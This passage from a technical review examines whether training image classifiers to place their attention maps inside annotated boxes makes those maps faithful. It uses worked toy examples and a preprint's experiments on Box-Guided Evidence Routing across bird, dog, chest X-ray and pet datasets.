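Suppose that an unguided network's map falls on the object 80% of the time when the network uses the object, and 10% of the time when it uses the background. (These numbers are invented.) If both kinds of network are equally common, a map on the object raises the probability that the network uses the object from 50% to 89%. Now suppose that a guidance loss raises the two rates to 95% and 90%. The same map then raises the probability only from 50% to 51%. It is almost no evidence that the network uses the object, because it would probably have appeared even if the network used the background.

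Testing a trained attention map on new images can't show whether the network's answers depend on the places the map marks. Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues scored their bottle networks on held-out images with the same map they had used in training, and call this a fair assessment of whether supervision affected the network's internal representation. It is fair for that purpose, because it shows that the network has learned a general rule for placing its map rather than memorising masks.

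Guidance changes the filters and weights that produce the answer as well as the map, so the network may come to use the object. The boats without water are good evidence that this happens. In the invented numbers, guidance might raise the share of networks that use the object from 50% to 80%, and a map on the object would then usually be right. But seeing the map would add less than one percentage point to that 80%, so the reason to believe the map would have to come from the boats.

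Changed features are not always better ones, either. Start the two-pixel network at (0, 1, 0), where the map is (4, 4) and the score is $o + b$. The energy in box is

$$E = \frac{v+w}{u+2v+w},$$

and its derivatives with respect to $u$, $v$ and $w$ are −1/4, 0 and 1/4. A training step that raises $E$ therefore lowers $u$ and raises $w$, for instance to (−0.1, 1, 0.1). The map becomes (4.4, 3.6), so the energy rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The score is now $0.9\,o + 1.1\,b$. It is still 8 on the training pictures, so the classification loss doesn't object, and the network depends more on the background than it did before guidance.

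This happens because the loss rewards activity in the object cell regardless of its source. If a network has separate detectors for object and background, it is better to reduce the loss by giving the background detector less weight. The direction of the change depends on the network and the data, and can't be determined from the map used in the loss.

### Tests before and after supervision

The most direct evidence would come from training the same network with and without spatial annotations and running the faithfulness tests on both. Few papers do this with convolutional classifiers, even among those from 2025 and 2026. Many studies report localisation, some report accuracy on shifted data, and few measure how well the map predicts the effect of changing the image.

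In 2019, Mitsuhara and colleagues found that deletion and insertion scores improved after retraining on human-edited gates. Among recent work, *CAMAL* comes closest to such a test. It set pixels to zero in the order given by the network's attention, then started from a black image and restored them in the same order. Across all its image-classification models and datasets, the area under the insertion curve was 35.3% higher for CAMAL than for an earlier method, and CAMAL also did better on deletion. These results are encouraging, but a comparison with another method doesn't show how much the masks themselves contributed.

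Insertion areas are also harder to compare between two networks than between two maps of one network, because one network may cope better with incomplete pictures. Suppose an unguided network has an insertion area of 0.80, against 0.60 for a random order, and a guided one has 0.88 against 0.75. The guided network scores higher, but its map beats the random order by only 0.13, compared with 0.20 for the unguided network. Networks trained on partly erased images, as in GAIN or Hide-and-Seek, are especially likely to have this advantage. Running the random order on both networks, as the sign-language study did for its one network, would reveal it.

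The warning in the title of *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) is justified because there is little evidence of faithfulness gains. One way to get more evidence is to keep the map being tested out of the training objective. Liang and colleagues do this by supervising a gate and then inspecting a Grad-CAM map that the loss never used.

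## Box-Guided Evidence Routing: evaluating a map that was not trained

Box-Guided Evidence Routing, or BGER, trains a gate to open inside a box and classifies the image from the gated features. Liang and colleagues then compute a Grad-CAM map from the features before the gate. Neither the training loss nor the choice of settings uses this map, so training can't fit it directly to the boxes. The work is an October 2026 preprint by a single group, which tested its own method.

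### A gate trained on boxes

Write $H_u$ for the list of feature values at cell $u$ of the last convolutional layer, and $U$ for the number of cells. The gate is a weighted sum of these values, squeezed to between 0 and 1 by the sigmoid function $\sigma$. The network multiplies it into the features, averages the result over the cells and applies the class weights $w_k$:

$$M_u = \sigma(g_u), \qquad g_u = v^\top H_u + b, \qquad s_k = \frac{1}{U}\sum_u M_u\, w_k^\top H_u + c_k .$$

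All classes share one gate, as in the Attention Branch Network. On a ResNet-50, the gate adds 2,049 weights, or 0.009% of the total. Once trained, the network needs no boxes.

The guidance loss compares the gate with the box $B$. It takes the average penalty for closed cells inside the box and the average penalty for open cells outside it, and gives the two equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = -\frac{1}{2}\Big[\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{u\in B}\log M_u + \frac{1}{U-|B|}\sum_{u\notin B}\log(1-M_u)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} .$$

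The balance matters for small boxes. Suppose that a box covers 10% of the cells. If the loss were a plain average over all cells, a gate with the value 0.1 everywhere would score 0.33 and one with the value 0.5 everywhere would score 0.69. Training would then favour a nearly closed gate that does not locate anything. With the balanced loss, the same two gates score 1.20 and 0.69, so closing the gate everywhere no longer helps. (For boxes that cover less than 2% or more than 98% of the grid, the program caps the weights.)

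Like the $L_1$ loss that Rao and colleagues tested, the balanced loss rewards filling the box. Liang and colleagues also trained gates with an energy loss. As expected, the energy loss gave a higher energy in box on bird photographs (0.859 versus 0.840), while the balanced loss gave a higher MaxBoxAccV2 (0.715 versus 0.658).

### Birds and dogs

The main experiment used the CUB birds. Liang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, for 15 passes through the data with each of three random seeds. For comparison, they also put the correct class's CAM through a sigmoid and applied the same balanced loss directly to the result. The table gives averages over all 5,794 test images.

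| Training | Accuracy | Energy in box | MaxBoxAccV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.584 |
| BGER, boxes train the gate | 0.748 | 0.840 | 0.715 |
| Boxes train the CAM itself | 0.737 | 0.837 | 0.769 |

The improvement from 0.584 to 0.715 is larger than the variation from the choice of test images or seeds. Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.126 to 0.134 for the gain, and the worst of the three BGER networks scored 0.709, compared with 0.585 for the best network trained only on labels. Accuracy did not measurably change.

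These numbers can be roughly compared with those of Choe and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50 on CUB and measured 0.630 for CAM and 0.824 for the few-shot baseline that learned only to separate foreground from background. The comparison is rough because they scored the map of the true class, whereas Liang and colleagues score the map of the predicted class, and the training also differed. But BGER trained on nearly 4,800 boxes and the baseline on about 1,000, so BGER is a poor choice for someone who only wants to find birds, though it has the advantage that its network still classifies them.

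Boxes help even when only some of the training images have them. In an earlier version of BGER with the energy loss, boxes for a tenth of the images raised MaxBoxAccV2 from 0.588 to 0.630, and boxes for all of them raised it to 0.663.

Training the CAM itself gave the best localisation but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Liang and colleagues conclude that the gate preserves accuracy better, but their tests with other weights make this less clear. At half the weight, the network with the trained CAM reached a MaxBoxAccV2 of 0.740 and an accuracy of 0.745, while the BGER network with the same seed reached 0.717 and 0.747. The difference in accuracy is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so direct training may be the better choice for a user who wants well-localised maps. The gate's advantage is mainly scientific, since it leaves Grad-CAM out of the loss and so allows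 evaluation on a map that was not trained.

On Stanford Dogs, a collection of photographs of dog breeds, BGER raised MaxBoxAccV2 from 0.757 to 0.832, while accuracy went from 0.880 to 0.878.

### How the gate can leak into the map

Taking the map from the features before the gate does not fully separate it from the gate. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the gradient of the class score, and in BGER the score depends on the features in two ways. They supply the evidence, and they also determine how far the gate opens. Liang and colleagues work out the Grad-CAM weights for a network that ends in average pooling and one layer of class weights:

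$$\alpha_k = \mu\, w_k + \beta_k\, v, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{U^2}\sum_u M_u, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{1}{U^2}\sum_u M_u(1-M_u)\, w_k^\top H_u .$$

Multiplying these weights by the features gives the map, before negative values are set to zero:

$$\alpha_k^\top H_u = \mu\, w_k^\top H_u + \beta_k\,(g_u - b).$$

The term with $\mu$ is the ordinary CAM, up to a constant factor. The term with $\beta_k$ is a copy of the gate before the sigmoid, and the gate was trained to match the box. A Grad-CAM map can therefore look better because it includes this copy of the gate, even if the evidence for the class has not moved.

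The effect appears in the toy network, whose feature maps are (4, 0; 0, 0) and (0, 0; 0, 4), with class weights of 1 and 0.5. A gate with weights 0.25 and −0.25 and no bias opens most at the top left. With this gate added, the Grad-CAM map becomes (0.57, 0; 0, 0.18), with 0.76 of its energy in the top left cell. Without the $\beta_k$ term, the map is (0.5, 0; 0, 0.25), and the top left cell's share is 0.67, the same as in the original CAM.

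The gradient-cutting test removes this term. The program uses the same gate values to compute the class score but treats them as constants when it computes the gradient. The predictions stay the same, and only the map can change. On the ResNet-50 for birds, cutting the gradient lowered MaxBoxAccV2 from 0.715 to 0.712, and the average correlation between maps made with and without the cut was 0.9999. So very little of the gain on this network came from the removed term.

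### Controls on ResNet-50

The other controls retrain the network with one part of the method changed. All scores are averages over three seeds on the full bird test set.

| Training | Accuracy | MaxBoxAccV2 | Share of BGER's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.749 | 0.584 | 0% |
| Frozen backbone | 0.731 | 0.597 | 10% |
| Shuffled boxes | 0.734 | 0.619 | 27% |
| Same box loss, no routing | 0.751 | 0.683 | 76% |
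| Gate with a bypass | 0.755 | 0.714 | 99% |
| BGER | 0.748 | 0.715 | 100% |

For the frozen backbone, Liang and colleagues took a network trained on labels, fixed all its convolutional layers, and trained only the gate and the final class weights. The features before the gate are therefore the same as in ordinary training. This network scored 0.597, so adding a gate and new class weights to the old features cannot produce most of the improvement.

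With shuffled boxes, each training image gets the box of another image in the same batch. These boxes have realistic sizes and positions but don't mark the bird in the picture. They produced about a quarter of the gain in MaxBoxAccV2, so a general preference for the middle of the frame does not explain most of it.

Energy in box gives a less favourable result. It rose from 0.788 with labels only to 0.829 with the wrong boxes, and the right boxes raised it a little further, to 0.840. About four fifths of the gain therefore required no information about where the bird was in each image. On photographs with a bird near the middle, higher energy in box is weak evidence that a network has learned to find the bird.

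The control without routing trains the same gate on the same boxes, but the classifier reads the original, ungated features. The gate's values therefore don't affect the class score, and the score's gradient doesn't pass through the gate. The box loss can improve the Grad-CAM map only by changing the features that the gate and the classifier share, or through the class weights adapting to those features. This network still reached 0.683. Routing the classification through the gate added another 0.032 on average, with gains of 0.034, 0.025 and 0.036 for the three seeds.

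In the version with a bypass, the gate can strengthen features by up to half but cannot remove any. This version scored 0.714, so blocking features outside the box seems unnecessary.

Liang and colleagues conclude from these results that most of the gain on ResNet-50 comes from changed features, and the evidence supports this well. The frozen network shows that the features have to change, and the network without routing shows that changing them is enough for three quarters of the gain. But the change could mean two very different things. The classifier may depend more on the bird, or the features may carry the same background information in cells that now lie over the bird. The controls all measure the position of the map, so they can't distinguish between these two explanations.

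How the boxes are used in training also matters. In experiments with the earlier energy version, training on labels alone gave 0.588, blacking out everything outside the box in the training images gave 0.595, and cropping to the box gave 0.592. A branch modelled on the Attention Branch Network and trained on the same boxes reached 0.606, compared with 0.668 for BGER. Cropping also reduced accuracy from 0.749 to 0.618, presumably because the test images were not cropped.

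The gain does not depend on how Grad-CAM weights the feature maps. On 500 test images, the score for HiResCAM, which does not average the gradient as Grad-CAM does, rose from 0.593 to 0.728. The score for Score-CAM, which uses no gradients and weights each feature map by the class score of the image masked with that map, rose from 0.590 to 0.734. But all three methods use the same changed features, so their agreement does not independently confirm that the maps are faithful.

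### Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T

Liang and colleagues repeated the bird experiment on ConvNeXt-T and on Swin-T, a small transformer that compares parts of the image within local windows. The scores are MaxBoxAccV2, and the last column gives the average correlation between the maps before and after cutting the gradient.

| Network | Labels only | Box loss, no routing | BGER | BGER, gradient cut | Correlation |
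|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.584 | 0.683 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.9999 |
| Swin-T | 0.280 | 0.317 | 0.896 | 0.256 | −0.16 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.291 | 0.288 | 0.253 | 0.255 | 0.974 |

The Swin-T result shows why the gradient-cutting test is needed. The method raises the score from 0.280 to 0.896, its greatest apparent success and far above any score on ResNet-50. Cutting the gradient through the gate lowers the score to 0.256, slightly below ordinary training, even though the network and its predictions are unchanged. The uncut map has a correlation of 0.91 with the gate. The 0.896 therefore mostly measures how well the gate matches the boxes, which training optimised directly.

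The formula for the Grad-CAM weights explains how this can happen, but it does not apply exactly to Swin-T because a normalisation layer sits between the features used for the map and those passed to the gate. The researchers therefore had to test the effect by experiment.

The gate affects the class score, and cutting its gradient leaves that influence out, so the cut map is not necessarily the more faithful of the two. The test only shows whether the improvement in the map remains without the trained gate's contribution to the gradient. On Swin-T it does not, so the high score is not evidence that the features improved.

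Scores from different types of network are also hard to compare. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) points out that Grad-CAM on Swin-B, a larger relative of Swin-T, produces a map of only 7×7 cells, each 32 pixels wide. A blob this coarse can do well in pointing tests just by landing on a large, central object. But the coarse grid alone can't explain why the ordinary Swin-T map scored only 0.280, because the map shaped by the gate scored 0.896 on the same grid.

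BGER made the map worse on ConvNeXt-T. In the gradient-cutting test, the score stayed the same whether or not the gradient passed through the gate, which confirms that the failure is real. Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues suspected that they had no success on ConvNeXt-T because they averaged the feature maps without weights. That can't fully explain BGER's failure, because its gate learns a weight for each feature map.

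The ConvNeXt-T map can be trained. Applying an energy loss directly to the CAM raised MaxBoxAccV2 from 0.291 to 0.370 with almost no drop in accuracy. A strongly weighted gate with the energy loss reached 0.333, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Nobody has established why gates do so poorly on this network.

### Chest X-rays

Two further experiments used DenseNet-121 networks and boxes drawn by radiologists. One set of images came from VinDr-CXR and the other from the 2018 pneumonia challenge of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), where the boxes mark cloudy areas of the lung. The networks gave a single score for whether an X-ray was abnormal. Liang and colleagues measured localisation only on X-rays with boxes, using the map for "abnormal" regardless of what the network predicted.

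| Images | Training | AUC | Energy in box | MaxBoxAccV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | Labels only | 0.851 | 0.147 | 0.142 |
| VinDr-CXR | BGER | 0.862 | 0.263 | 0.209 |
| VinDr-CXR | Boxes train the CAM itself | 0.885 | 0.402 | 0.361 |
| RSNA | Labels only | 0.985 | 0.189 | 0.200 |
| RSNA | BGER | 0.988 | 0.379 | 0.427 |
| RSNA | Boxes train the CAM itself | 0.986 | 0.568 | 0.420 |

BGER improved the maps on both sets, but on VinDr-CXR they remained poor, with nearly three quarters of the energy outside the boxes. Training the CAM directly worked much better on that set. On the RSNA images, the two methods were about equal on MaxBoxAccV2, but training the CAM directly put far more of the energy inside the boxes. The differences in AUC are too small to separate from the variation between three runs.

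The two localisation measures can even move in opposite directions on a single X-ray. In 181 of the 1,422 RSNA test images with boxes, BGER increased the energy in box but reduced the best overlap achievable at any threshold. The energy version of BGER produced a larger divergence on MRI scans of the lower spine, where energy in box rose from 0.057 to 0.108 but MaxBoxAccV2 fell from 0.163 to 0.046.

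DenseNet-121 kept 94% of its MaxBoxAccV2 gain on the RSNA images and 78% on VinDr-CXR when the gradient was cut, so it behaves more like ResNet-50 than like Swin-T. Liang and colleagues did not report the version without routing for the X-rays, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from changed features alone. They also did not test the networks on X-rays from another source, where relying less on shortcuts would matter most.

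### Corrupting the bird or the background

To test the classifier without a map, Liang and colleagues corrupted either the inside or the outside of the box in 1,000 bird photographs. They used random noise and blur separately, at three strengths, and averaged the accuracies. These are the results at the highest strength, with the standard deviation over three seeds:

| Corrupted region | Labels only | BGER |
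|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.711 ± 0.024 | 0.720 ± 0.027 |
| Bird | 0.048 ± 0.006 | 0.021 ± 0.006 |

Both differences are in the direction one would expect if the BGER network relied more on the bird. But with the background corrupted, BGER's advantage is only nine images in a thousand, and the standard deviations are nearly three times that, so this result is compatible with no effect.

The difference is clearer when the bird is corrupted. Out of a thousand images, the ordinary network got 48 right and the BGER network got 21, a difference of 27, which is more than four times the standard deviation. Guessing among 200 species would get about five right. The ordinary network may have recognised a few species from their habitat or from what remained visible of the bird. BGER's lower score could mean that it uses the habitat less, or that noise disturbs its recognition of birds more easily.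 A large gain under background corruption would have supported the first explanation, but the measured gain is tiny.

The ordinary network already depended little on the background. It classified about 75% of the intact test photographs correctly and still got 71% right when the background was badly corrupted. When the bird was corrupted, it got almost everything wrong. The large rise in the map's score, from 0.584 to 0.715, therefore came with at most a small change in behaviour. Much of the rise probably reflects better coverage of the bird's outline, which raises MaxBoxAccV2 but makes little difference to recognising the species.

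The energy version showed the same pattern under ten standard types of corruption. At the highest strength, its accuracy was 0.733 with the background corrupted, against 0.720 for ordinary training, and 0.098 with the bird corrupted, against 0.127. In a deletion test, where lower is better, the area under the curve fell from 0.082 to 0.067, but without each network's score for a random deletion order, it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the map.

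Liang and colleagues also counted answers that had a probability of at least 0.9 but less than half of the map's energy in the box. The share of such answers fell from 1.24% to 0.06%, a difference of roughly 70 of the 5,794 images. Because this measure depends on the position of the map, the drop does not show that those answers had relied on the background before.

A different group found a similar gap between localisation and faithfulness on brain scans. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* tests a method that uses no masks in training and instead rewards a ResNet-50 when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped image matches the flipped or cropped map of the original. On 3,064 scans from 233 patients, the share of the map inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. The insertion area improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion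 area got worse, from 0.36 to 0.41. A third test, which removes whole regions of the image, gave 0.57 for both networks. The insertion and deletion changes are about as large as the variation between groups of patients, so the tests show no clear change in faithfulness.

### A better-placed map with a background shortcut

An appendix to the preprint describes a case in which the classifier depended heavily on the background. Liang and colleagues built this case from Oxford-IIIT Pet, a collection of cat and dog photographs. They combined the animals with new backgrounds that were correlated with species in training. The animals and backgrounds came from separate sets of photographs, which prevented a background from containing traces of the animal that had originally stood in front of it.

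The researchers trained one network with the balanced loss on a gate and another with the same loss on the CAM, then ran two tests. In the first, they gave the networks images of only the animals, with equal numbers of each species. In the second, they swapped the background behind an animal and counted how often the predicted species changed.

| Training | Energy in box | MaxBoxAccV2 | Predictions changed by a new background |
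|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes train the gate | 0.348 | 0.235 | 74% |
| Boxes train the CAM itself | 0.615 | 0.503 | 74% |

On the animals alone, the networks got between 50% and 52% right, about what guessing would achieve. They had learned almost nothing usable about cats and dogs, and most of their answers changed with the background. Yet the network with the trained CAM had more than 60% of its map's energy in the box.

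The two networks depended equally on the background, although one had a much better map. Judging them by energy in box or MaxBoxAccV2 would have suggested a difference in robustness that did not appear in the swap test. As in the two-pixel network of the previous section, the cells over the animal may have carried information from the background, which a gate can't remove. Liang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

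The appendix describes the maps as strongly concentrated, which is too strong for the gated network, since 65% of its energy lay outside the box. It also gives no results for a network trained on labels only. Such a network's predictions might have changed even more often than 74% of the time, in which case the boxes would have helped a little. The experiment therefore can't show that supervision had no effect on the shortcut, but it does show that a network's map can lie mostly on the animal while its prediction still comes from the background.
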